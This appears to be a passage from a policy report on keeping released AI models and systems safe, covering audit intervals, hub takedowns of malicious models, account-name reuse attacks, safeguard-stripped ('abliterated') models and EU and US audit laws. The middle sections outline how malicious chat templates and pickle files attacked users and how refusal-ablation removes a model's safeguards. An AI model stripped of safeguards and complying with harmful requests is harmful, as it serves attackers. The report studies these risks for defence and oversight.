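A cooperative provider can offer stronger evidence, such as a mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer. According to the 2025 study of log probabilities, one such system took several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion weights, which is far too slow for a chat service. Faster methods also require the provider's cooperation.

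### How often to repeat an audit

If an auditor can't tell when a system changes, the alternative is to repeat the audit at regular intervals. A simple model shows how much this achieves. Let r be the total rate at which the system's components change, and T the time between audits. If changes happen at random, the probability that nothing has changed by time t after an audit is e^(−rt). The average of this over the whole interval, from 0 to T, is (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT), which is the share of time the system spends in the state the auditor examined. The share of time in an unaudited state is therefore

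1 − (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT)

The table applies this formula to the two measured rates for served models and to two invented ones.

| Changes per year | Yearly audits | Monthly audits | Weekly audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 (log-probability study) | 33% | 3% | 1% |
| 2.4 (border-input study) | 62% | 9% | 2% |
| 12 (one component changing monthly) | 92% | 37% | 11% |
| 60 (five components changing monthly) | 98% | 80% | 41% |

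When changes are rare compared with audits, the share of time a system spends unaudited is roughly rT/2, where r is the rate of change and T is the interval between audits. Halving the interval therefore halves the unaudited time. To keep the share below 5% when one component changes once a month, an auditor would have to repeat the audit about every three days. With five components that each change once a month, the interval falls to about 15 hours. Repeating a full audit of Plover's assistant that often would be impractical, because running its 300 tasks once takes five hours.

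These figures are only illustrations. Real changes often come in groups, such as when a company releases a new version, and many of them don't matter. If only one change in ten affects safety, the auditor can use a tenth of the rate, which reduces the 80% in the table to about 21%. But nobody knows which changes are harmless until someone has examined them.

The formula also assumes that each audit examines whatever is there at the time. A statistical test that only looks for a change can miss it. If the test's power is 33%, as API-TAIL's was against one substitute, detecting the change takes three rounds on average, provided the rounds are independent. Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of raising at least one in a year if the service never changes. The auditor should therefore repeat any positive test before starting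 a full audit.

Auditing after each change is more efficient than auditing on a fixed schedule, but it works only when the auditor can see the changes. For Plover's files, including the one that the code downloads, a program can compare the hashes with those of the audited versions every time the model loads and stop if any differ, so that no unaudited version of those files runs. For a served model, hourly monitoring with border inputs can reveal many changes within hours, but it will miss some.

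Neither approach works for Plover's web search. The pages change all the time, so r is very large and the formula gives nearly 100% for any practical interval. The auditor can only repeat the live test on a sample of questions and track the rate of harmful answers.

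## What does removal after publication achieve?

Suppose someone discovers that the file Plover's code downloads has become malicious. The hub disables the repository that holds the file, and anyone who then tries to load Plover for the first time gets an error. But people who loaded Plover last week still have the malicious file on their disks, where the hub can't delete it.

### How a hub removes a model

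A removal can start with a scan or a report. On Hugging Face, a user who reports a repository chooses a reason, such as a legal or ethical problem, and writes an explanation. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, this opens a public discussion. Other visitors can then see the accusation, but the repository's owner can see it too. Ali and Case instead reported the malware they found to Hugging Face's security team, as did HiddenLayer.

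Hugging Face can then remove the content, disable access to it, or suspend the owner's account, according to its April 2025 policy, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content* lists a milder measure, unranking, which presumably makes a repository less prominent without stopping downloads.

ConductAtlas records that Hugging Face's policy makes malicious code subject to "immediate action", but Hugging Face can flag a model without removing it. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes one of the two cases of real-world malware from ModelShield's main scan. When Ali reported the model on 5 May 2026, Hugging Face had already flagged it as unsafe, but anyone could still download it.

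Some reports are mistaken. In *🚩 Report*, Lionhearrtt complained about a suspicious upload on Hugging Face. The uploader replied that it was a 44-byte file demonstrating a bug in software that reads GGUF files, and Lionhearrtt accepted the explanation. If Hugging Face removed every reported repository, it would also delete legitimate security research.

Removal can also be temporary. A Space is a web application that runs on Hugging Face's servers. In *🚩 Report*, a staff member, no-mad, told the owner of a Space that its gallery broke the content policy. The owner could still edit the Space, and no-mad offered to reinstate it once the owner had removed the offending material or added safeguards.

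Copyright complaints follow a more formal procedure. Hugging Face checks the complaint, informs the uploader and disables the content. If the uploader files an objection that meets the legal requirements, the complainant has 14 US business days to take legal action before the content can return, according to ConductAtlas. Hugging Face also reserves the right to moderate further kinds of content as machine learning develops, but ConductAtlas notes that the clause sets no notice period or deadline for appeals.

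### Which copies survive

Disabling a repository affects only one source of the model. What survives elsewhere depends on whether the harm comes from code in the package or from the weights. The table gives the likely results, based on how the formats work.

| Copy | Malicious code in the package | Harmful ability in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Files in a user's cache | Stays | Stays |
| Mirror on another hub | Stays | Stays |
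| Version converted to another format | Depends on both formats | Mostly stays |
| Fine-tuned descendant (a model someone made by training this one further) | Stays only if the developer also copied the infected file | Often stays, though further training can weaken it |

Converting a model to another format can remove malicious code by accident. If someone converts a malicious pickle file to safetensors, the new file contains only the model's weights, though the person may have run the malicious code by opening the original. A malicious chat template is more likely to remain after conversion, because people who convert models usually want to keep the template.

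A hub can find exact copies of a removed file by searching for its hash, but this won't find converted copies. Exact copies can also remain on hubs that don't search for them. Faisal reports that after Hugging Face disabled the five malicious GGUF models, a copy of one was still available on Ollama with its malicious template intact.

The original uploader can also come back. TechRadar's *Hugging Face platform hijacked to send out Android malware* describes a campaign that used a Hugging Face repository to deliver a malicious phone app. The security company Bitdefender counted more than 6,000 commits in under a month. After the repository came down, another appeared with new icons and the same malicious code. A hub can automatically block files whose hashes match those it has already removed, but changing an icon gives an app's file a new hash.

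### Removing the other end

If malware in a downloaded file has to contact another computer before it can do harm, shutting down that computer protects people who have the file but haven't opened it yet.

This may have helped with the fake Qwen2 model that ModelShield found in March 2026, which would have given an attacker control of the user's computer. Its file contained one fixed address, on a server the attacker rented from Amazon. Ali and Case reported both the model and the server, and say Amazon acted on the report. If Amazon shut the server down, every copy of the file lost its connection to the attacker, including copies that Hugging Face couldn't remove.

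Removing the web page that supplied the false privacy filter's command would likewise have disabled the loader in all seven repositories that used it. But removing it wouldn't have helped people who had already run the loader, because the program had probably stolen their passwords by then.

Nobody can disable a harmful ability this way if it is stored in the weights, because the model can use it without an outside connection. Removal can cut off access to a model that runs only on its owner's servers. For example, when Hugging Face disables a Space, everyone who used it loses access at once, although people who copied its code can run it elsewhere.

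### How many people downloaded the malware

The table shows download counts for four cases. The first three are the false privacy filter, the malicious GGUF models and the fake Qwen2 model. The fourth, which ModelShield found on Hugging Face later in 2026, is a fake version of MiniLM, a small text model.

| Case | Time online | Downloads shown | Problem with the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| False privacy filter | Under 18 hours at the time of the count | About 244,000 | Almost certainly inflated |
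| Five GGUF models | About four to eight days, or up to 15 by another account | 2,428 at the time of Düzgün's report, later 2,807 | Leaves out the copy on Ollama |
| Fake Qwen2 model | Three days before the report, then up to two more | 108 at the time of the report | May include the uploader's own tests |
| Fake MiniLM model | Under an hour before ModelShield detected it | 126 at detection | Probably includes many automated downloads |

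It is unclear how long the GGUF models were online. Faisal dates the uploads to between 21 and 24 November. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, which summarises an article by the Japanese site GIGAZINE, dates the first of Mir2k's two models to 14 November. If so, the hidden program was dormant for up to 12 days before the owner changed the templates. Faisal wrote on 28 November that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, while 黃, in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, dates the full takedown to 29 November. Time zones may explain the difference.

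Many of the downloads may be automated. The fake MiniLM model came from an obscure account, so 126 people are unlikely to have found it within an hour. Security companies, researchers and mirrors download new models automatically, and ModelShield alone has scanned hundreds of thousands. If an unknown model can get 126 downloads in an hour, the fake Qwen2 model's 108 downloads in three days may include very few victims.

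Some of the downloads may also have been the uploader's own. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) lists 12 commits to that repository in two days, which suggests that somebody was revising the malicious file. A person doing that would probably download the file to check that it worked.

Some download counts are fake. The false privacy filter needed nearly four downloads a second to reach 244,000 in 18 hours. HiddenLayer found that 657 of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository had names in one of two patterns typical of automatically generated accounts. The inflated figures helped the attackers by moving the repository to the top of Hugging Face's trending list, where real people could find it.

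News coverage can present a download count as a number of victims. Fadilpašić wrote in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* that the malware had gone to more than 240,000 computers. Even if every download had been genuine, the malware would have harmed only people who used Windows and ran the script.

Faisal is more careful about the GGUF models. He notes that downloads are not the same as people, and therefore calls 2,428 an upper limit on the number of users affected. The actual number could be higher, because a company can download a model once and copy it to a hundred computers, and Hugging Face's counter doesn't include anyone who used the copy on Ollama.

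The date of a download also matters, because people who downloaded one of Mir2k's models before 26 November received the hidden program but not the template with instructions for starting it. The later rise in downloads from 2,428 to 2,807 is hard to interpret because it came after Düzgün published his findings. Some of those 379 downloads were probably by researchers who wanted to examine the files.

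After a removal, a hub could improve on these figures by reporting, for each revision, how many different accounts and organisations downloaded the malicious file, excluding known scanners. These counts wouldn't measure how many people opened the file, but they would be much closer to the number of people at risk.

### When someone else takes over a deleted name

Removing a model can create a new risk if other systems still request it by name. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this Model Namespace Reuse.

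A Hugging Face model's address is the owner's name followed by the model's name, as in `saltmarsh/plover-7b`. Unit 42 found that when an owner deleted an account, the account name became available again. A stranger could register it, create a model with the old name and upload different files. Any system that loaded the model by name alone would receive the stranger's version.

If the owner deletes the account without transferring the model, users get an error until somebody re-registers the name, so they have a chance to notice. If the owner first transfers the model to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one. Users' code keeps working after the owner deletes the old account, so they have no reason to update it. But if a stranger registers the old name and recreates the model there, the redirect stops and users receive the stranger's model without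 interruption.

Suppose a larger company buys Saltmarsh, moves Plover to its own account and deletes the Saltmarsh account. A hospital that installed Plover a year ago still loads `saltmarsh/plover-7b` every time its server restarts. It receives the genuine model until somebody else claims the name.

Two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, had catalogues that offered Hugging Face models whose owners had deleted their accounts. Researchers at Unit 42 registered some of the abandoned names, uploaded models containing code that would connect back to the researchers, and deployed those models through the catalogues. They gained access to the environment running the model on both services, though on Google's this was a container with limited reach. They removed the code afterwards.

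They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models with available names. Kaggle's catalogue contained vulnerable models too, so people who had never visited Hugging Face could have been exposed.

Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose owners' accounts no longer exist and prevents users from deploying them on Vertex AI. Unit 42 also discussed the problem with Microsoft and Hugging Face. It says the risk remains and describes no change by either company, though they may have acted since.

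If Google's scan only checks whether the owner's account exists, it will miss a name that a stranger registers within hours of the account's deletion, because an account with that name will exist again by the next scan. A hub could prevent this by never releasing the name of an account whose models people have downloaded. This would be only a small inconvenience, since newcomers can choose another name.

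Users can protect themselves by pinning a model to a specific commit. If a stranger takes over the name, the model will then fail to load unless the stranger uploads the original files. Unit 42 also recommends that organisations keep their own copies of important models and search their code for references to names that are available to register. The search should include comments and default settings, because Unit 42 found vulnerable names in example notebooks and documentation.

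### Removing models for what they can produce

A hub rarely has a good reason to leave working malware where people might run it by mistake. Removing a model because of its possible outputs is harder to justify, because the same model may have both harmful and legitimate uses. A moderator can judge a single image but can't review every image or answer a model could produce, so the hub has to decide from the model's description, its training data and a sample of its output.

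Besides removing models, hubs can attach licences that forbid certain uses, require users to accept conditions before downloading, or filter uploads automatically. Licences have little effect on people who intend to break them. Requiring users to accept conditions at least gives the hub or the publisher a record of which accounts downloaded the model.

Removing models from one site can move the problem to another. Civitai, a site where people share image-generating models, banned models that imitate real people in 2025, and users reportedly re-uploaded many of them to Hugging Face. These models are often adapters, which are small and quick to upload again.

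Hugging Face had a reason to act on these models, because its *Announcing our new Community Policy* emphasises consent, including consent to how people are represented. But when the non-profit AI Forensics tested popular image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face in summer 2026, seven of the top nine undressed a woman in an AI-generated picture when asked, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. Only 3% of the Spaces that AI Forensics audited moderated their output at all.

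AI Forensics also set up its own image-editing Space, which collected requests without producing images and had no sign that it was meant for sexual images. In one week it received 1,081 requests. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 6.7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor. These shares may not apply to other Spaces, since they come from only one Space over one week.

Policies on models with their safeguards removed are less clear. These models are often called "abliterated", after a technique that grew out of research by Arditi and colleagues in 2024. They found that a small part of a model's internal activity can determine whether it refuses a request, and that removing this part makes the model much less likely to refuse. In July, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that their safeguards had been removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load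 of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

That is about 0.2% of the models on the site. The tags show how publishers describe their models, so they are weak evidence of how capable or dangerous the models are. One model can also appear many times, because people publish it in several sizes and formats.

Hugging Face prohibits models designed for breaking into systems or writing malicious code. In early October, it took down a modified version of the Chinese language model GLM-5.3 with a name that advertised it for offensive cyber work. According to Stokel-Walker, the same account still offered another modified GLM-5.3 to users who accepted its conditions, and other publishers still advertised models for cyberattacks. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed only one of these models.

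If Hugging Face acted because of the model's name, a publisher could comply by renaming the model, which would leave the weights just as dangerous. It should apply the same test to similar models if it acted because of what the model could do. In an older statement, Hugging Face said it considers a model's origin, how its developers handle it and how people have used it. These criteria could justify treating similar models differently, but outsiders can't check whether they did unless the company gives its reasons.

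### The case for hosting them

The strongest argument for hosting models without safeguards is that researchers need them. People who study how models refuse requests have to compare versions that refuse with versions that don't, and security teams may need a model that will help them attack their own systems. Safeguards also block some harmless requests, as Gemma-7B's refusals in An and colleagues' experiment suggest.

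Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a tool for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that the process only turns a model into an "answering machine". Since anyone with the original weights can use such a tool, removing the modified copies wouldn't stop a determined criminal. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but thinks offering everyone ready-made models is a separate problem. Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

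How much removing a modified model would achieve depends on how many people would modify the original themselves if they couldn't download the modified version. Nobody in this debate offers a measurement of that. Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic's findings that GLM-5.3 could exploit known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts, and that a version without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request in another test. These findings show that such a model could help an attacker, but not how much harder an attack would become if only the original model were available.

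Security research also needs examples of real malware. Most of the malicious files in the PickleBall comparison came from Hugging Face. If hubs permanently deleted every such file, new scanners would be harder to test. GitHub says that when attackers are actively using code, it usually restricts access to logged-in users, contacts the owner where possible and allows appeals. It does not try to remove every copy of material that has legitimate uses. A model hub could likewise move malicious samples to an area where researchers have to apply for access and ordinary loading software can't fetch them.

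The research argument for keeping a model public is much weaker for models of real people. Researchers rarely need a public model of a particular private person, and removal helps that person even if some copies survive, because fewer people will come across the model.

### Telling people who already have a copy

Removal stops new downloads from one place, and the missing page may alert some users that something was wrong. It doesn't delete the copies people already have, so HiddenLayer and the people who found the fake Qwen2 model published advice for anyone who had downloaded the files. Neither report mentions Hugging Face notifying those users, and someone who doesn't read security news might never learn of the problem.

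When a hub removes a malicious model, it could also notify the people who have already downloaded it. As an invented example, suppose 100 people a day download the model and the hub removes it after five days. If a notice reaches 60% of those 500 people and half of those it reaches act on it, 150 people are safer. Without a notice, the hub would have had to remove the model a day and a half earlier to protect as many people. If the malware has already run, a notice can only limit the damage.

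The hub can most easily reach people who had to log in to download the model. For anonymous downloads, it could send a warning through the loading software. When Transformers contacts the hub to check for a newer revision, the hub could reply that it has removed the cached revision for security reasons, and the library could refuse to load it. This wouldn't reach offline computers or people who use other software. The hub could also notify publishers whose repositories name the removed model as their starting point, so they can check their own versions.

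A useful notice would list the hashes of the malicious files and the dates when they were available. It would also explain what a user had to do to start the malware, so that people who never opened the files don't wipe their computers unnecessarily.

Deleting the model is often not enough. The program from the false privacy filter ran once and didn't survive a restart, so a computer could look clean after an attacker had copied its passwords. HiddenLayer advises affected users to reinstall Windows, and to use a different device to replace passwords and move cryptocurrency. The program in Mir2k's models installs itself so that it keeps running after a restart, and it would remain after the user deleted the model.

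Notices would achieve much less when a hub removes a model because of what it can produce. Most people who downloaded a model without safeguards wanted it because it had none, and telling them that the hub no longer offers it might encourage them to make another copy.

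## Who has to keep checking after release?

Suppose a hospital uses Plover, with web search turned on, to answer questions from its staff. In March the search company changes its ranking, a site with wrong drug doses moves near the top, and Plover starts repeating those doses. Saltmarsh's files haven't changed, the hub's scans find nothing, and an auditor approved the whole system in January. Saltmarsh, the hub and the auditor may each have done their job, but the staff are getting dangerous advice.

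### What each party can see and change

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Saltmarsh, the developer | Its own files and tests, and any problems that users report | The weights, code, template and search settings, in a new revision that users may not install |
| The hub | Every file in the repository and every edit | Its warnings, and whether the repository stays available |
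| The hospital, which assembles the system | The queries, the returned pages and the answers, if it keeps logs | The revision it loads, the system prompt, the tools, and whether search is on |
| The auditor | Whatever the others provide while the audit lasts | Nothing directly |

The search company and the owner of the file that Plover's code downloads also matter. Saltmarsh wrote the line that downloads the file and could put a copy in the repository instead, so Saltmarsh is fairly clearly responsible for the file.

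Nobody is clearly responsible for the search results. Saltmarsh chose the search service but can't see what the hospital's staff ask. The search company sees the queries, but it may not know that a model will turn its results into advice on doses. The hospital may have assumed that Saltmarsh had tested the search tool, but Saltmarsh may have tested it only on other topics. Tlaie and Farrell note that the division of responsibility between companies that provide models and those that build on them is often unclear, which makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for harm.

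The hospital is best placed to take on the main duty of checking, since only it can both record the pages and turn search off the same day. To check well, it needs to know which topics and search conditions Saltmarsh's tests covered. A hospital can reasonably demand this information from a supplier under contract, but it has little leverage over a stranger who uploaded a free model.

### The European Union's rules

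The EU AI Act puts continuing duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. They must evaluate these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. The European Commission says the Code is voluntary and its safety chapter is relevant to only a limited number of companies.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers models but not AI systems, the products that companies build around models. Evaluations still have to match the model's expected use, for example by adapting the tools and the scaffolding (part of the harness), according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). A developer that expects its model to search the web should therefore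 test it with search, though it can't test the particular tools that a customer adds a year later.

The Code also requires independent outside evaluators, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes two exceptions. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if it has already shown the model to be comparably safe, or if it can't find any after reasonable efforts. The second exception could excuse many developers while qualified evaluators are scarce. Developers that do use outside evaluators must give them adequate access, which can include access to the model's internal activity and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

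Developers still have some duties after release. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists monitoring of models on the market among the Code of Practice's methods for analysing risk. Developers should also update their safety framework after significant changes in the model "or its environment", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Under the Code, they should update their report on the model if a change, such as access to additional tools, undermines the reasons for accepting its risks. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a compliance template with sections on monitoring and report updates.

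None of this would help the hospital, because Plover is too small. The AI Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so a model with seven billion weights would reach the threshold only after about 240 trillion tokens. Even for a larger model, a change in one search company's ranking would do little to undermine an assessment of large-scale harm.

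The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, which include some medical ones, come closest to covering a new tool. They require a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. An assessor would probably treat changing search results as foreseen. Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's duties. Companies that supply components for these systems must agree in writing to share the necessary information, but the Act exempts most free and open-source components. These rules don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

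The Digital Services Act gives hubs a different duty. A hub that stores users' files and serves people in the EU must let anyone report illegal content, decide on each report promptly and carefully, and give the uploader reasons for removing anything. If it ignores a sufficiently precise report, it can lose its protection from liability. It has no general duty to look for illegal content itself. A report of malware in Plover's repository could start this process, but a report of the wrong doses probably couldn't, since a model isn't illegal just because it can repeat a false web page. A report has to give the exact location of the content, so reporting one repository doesn't cover copies elsewhere.

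### Illinois and California

Illinois's law on advanced models, adopted in July 2026, requires an independent audit, unlike the equivalent laws in California and New York, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement applies to developers with annual revenue over $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028.

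The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and checks whether the developer has met the Act's requirements, such as publishing and following a safety framework. The Act does not require the auditor to run the model, and even a full yearly test would leave a frequently changing system unaudited for most of the year.

Developers must also publish a report before or when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" one. Each developer describes in its framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. One company could count adding a new tool as substantial while another doesn't, and both would comply if they followed their published frameworks. The auditor could report a departure from the framework, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the definition is good.

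The Act covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in one incident or cause over $1 billion of damage. It excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. Pages that a model finds on the open web are already public, so this excludes much of the risk from web search. The Act also excludes harm caused by a model together with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. Password theft by a repository's custom code would probably fall under that exclusion.

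MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* adds that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so a harmed customer couldn't sue under it.

California adopted two laws about auditors in September 2026. The first, *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026), has a state agency designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The framework is voluntary, according to the California State Senate's press release on the signing, so nobody has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant but doesn't settle the case.

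Under an earlier draft, approved organisations would have certified models and withdrawn certificates from those that no longer met the requirements. A developer whose model held a certificate at the time of an injury would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care. Courts would then have had to consider whether a certificate was still valid after the developer had added a tool. The enacted law has no certificates, so this question does not arise.

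The second law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Their reports must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access they had. An auditor who couldn't see the pages that a model had retrieved would have to disclose this if the audit covered those pages. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's reporting standards instead.

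The table shows whether a change to a component triggers a new assessment under each set of rules.

| Rules | New tool | Changed data source | New adapter | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Updated report, if the change is serious enough | Not named as a trigger, but a serious change in use could count | Updated report, if the developer's further training changes the model enough | Published, voluntary |
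| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, if it is a substantial modification | Same test | Same test | Not yet applicable |
| Digital Services Act | No | No | No | In force, but the hub acts on reports, not changes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Not mentioned, so the developer's framework decides | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, though fine-tuning counts towards the computing threshold | First audits due from 2028 |
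| California SB 813 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Agency's criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Register due by January 2029 |

### Open hubs and curated catalogues

Because these rules don't apply to most hub models, many organisations rely on a catalogue whose operator decides what to admit. Microsoft, for example, offers a selection of Hugging Face models. It requires the safetensors format and scanning, and limits custom code. An open hub publishes models before scanning them, so the user has to interpret the warnings.

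These rules reduce the risk of malicious code, but none of them affects a misleading chat template or a false web page. Unit 42 showed that a catalogue can also deliver a stranger's model under an abandoned account name. The catalogue can prevent this by serving a stored copy of the revision that the operator checked.

Plover would have trouble getting into a strict catalogue because its new kind of layer needs custom code. Few repositories have custom code, but new architectures are the most likely to need it, so such a catalogue excludes a disproportionate share of new research. Saltmarsh could ask the maintainers of Transformers to add the layer to their library, and Plover would then need no custom code. The maintainers would have to review the layer instead, and they may not have time for every small company's design.

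Requiring safetensors probably excludes more users for now, because many popular repositories still offered only pickle in 2025. Most of these exclusions can be avoided by converting the weights on an isolated computer. The requirement mainly hurts people who depend on old models that nobody maintains.

A large organisation can also run its own catalogue. To decide how strict it should be, Brandes grades how firmly the organisation has identified a component, how well it controls the route by which the component enters, and how well it can withdraw the component later. The more power the component will have, the higher all three grades must be. To use Plover in a live system, the hospital would therefore have to admit it only through an approved route with scanning and records, and be able to withdraw it quickly. A trial in a sandbox would need much less.

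This rule lets people experiment with models that no strict catalogue would accept. Brandes expects organisations to keep direct downloads for experiments and move to scanned or managed copies for serious use. But his framework doesn't fit services that a company uses without installing them, so it gives the hospital little help with the search service.

### Proposals for continuing outside audit

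Audits could come in grades, so that a buyer knows what an approval covers. The lowest grade might confirm only that the files match a tested revision. A higher grade could add a test of the assembled system with its real tools, and the highest could add access to logs and a duty to retest after specified changes. The hospital would need the highest grade if staff act on Plover's answers, but a student trying the model at home could manage with the lowest. The certificate should name the tools and search service tested, because buyers can't tell from the word "audited" which ones were included.

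Tlaie and Farrell want evaluators to have deeper access to the model itself, and national bodies to accredit the evaluators. They cite the Digital Services Act's audits of very large online platforms, which include access to source code, as evidence that such scrutiny is feasible. Their proposals would help an auditor find a hidden trigger in Plover's weights. They would also let the auditor compare a model's safety before and after fine-tuning, and the same comparison would work for a new adapter. The auditor would need the hospital's logs to find the wrong doses.

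Those logs may not be enough either. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether Plover's wrong doses harmed patients. Saltmarsh knows what it changed, the search company knows when the ranking changed, and the hospital knows which patients received which drugs, but each may refuse to share its data with the others. OpenMined proposes a secure enclave, a special chip that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. Each of the three would load its data into the enclave, and the auditor would receive only the approved result. The auditor could then answer a question that none of the three could answer alone, unless one of them vetoed the analysis.

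In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to accept outside evaluators embedded in their laboratories. An embedded evaluator could examine a new system prompt or tool before release and repeat a test the same afternoon, which a yearly auditor can't do. The evaluator could also learn about changes to served models that outside tests detect only statistically. The arrangement's value will depend on its terms, above all whether the evaluator can choose what to examine and publish the findings without the company's approval. So far the pledges are better evidence of what the companies intend than of what evaluators can see. The pledges don't cover what customers add later, or the models of small publishers like Saltmarsh.

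### Cost, confidentiality and independence

The usual cost objection is that there are too few qualified auditors and that small developers couldn't afford them. There are few public estimates of what audits would cost. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that administering an earlier version of the auditor register would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year, excluding the audits themselves. MultiState estimates that Illinois's start date gives people roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

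Tlaie and Farrell reply that waiting would let poor practices become established, and suggest starting with the most powerful models and high-stakes uses. Illinois limits its duty to large companies. The agency behind SB 813 must also, where practicable, let companies reuse audits done for similar requirements.

Some continuing checks take little work. Suppose search results cause a harmful answer to 1% of the hospital's questions, and a pharmacist reads 50 randomly chosen answers a week. The chance that the sample includes at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, in the first week and about 87% over four weeks. Detection is slow for a dangerous error, so the hospital should take more of its sample from questions about doses.

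Developers also worry that auditors will leak trade secrets or help attackers. Illinois lets them insist that auditors work on the company's premises, and lets them restrict taking notes and keeping copies. These rules protect secrets, but they make it hard to tell next year whether anything has changed. One solution is to let auditors keep only the hashes of the files they examined, since a hash of a large file reveals almost nothing about its content. (A very short prompt is an exception, because someone could guess it and compare the hashes.)

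Independence is harder to secure because the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and a developer can't make payment depend on the result. AB 1405 bars auditors from reviewing their own work. It also bars them from assigning an audit to anyone who, as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months, had a major role in what is being audited. An embedded evaluator who helped design a safeguard would therefore be a poor choice to audit it later.

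Under these rules, auditors still have an incentive to please the company so that it hires them again next year. A state could remove that incentive by assigning auditors itself or requiring companies to change them regularly. The Illinois audit provisions and the two California laws do neither. Assigned auditors would know less about the company at first, so each audit would cost more, but they would have less reason to overlook a problem the company would prefer not to publish.
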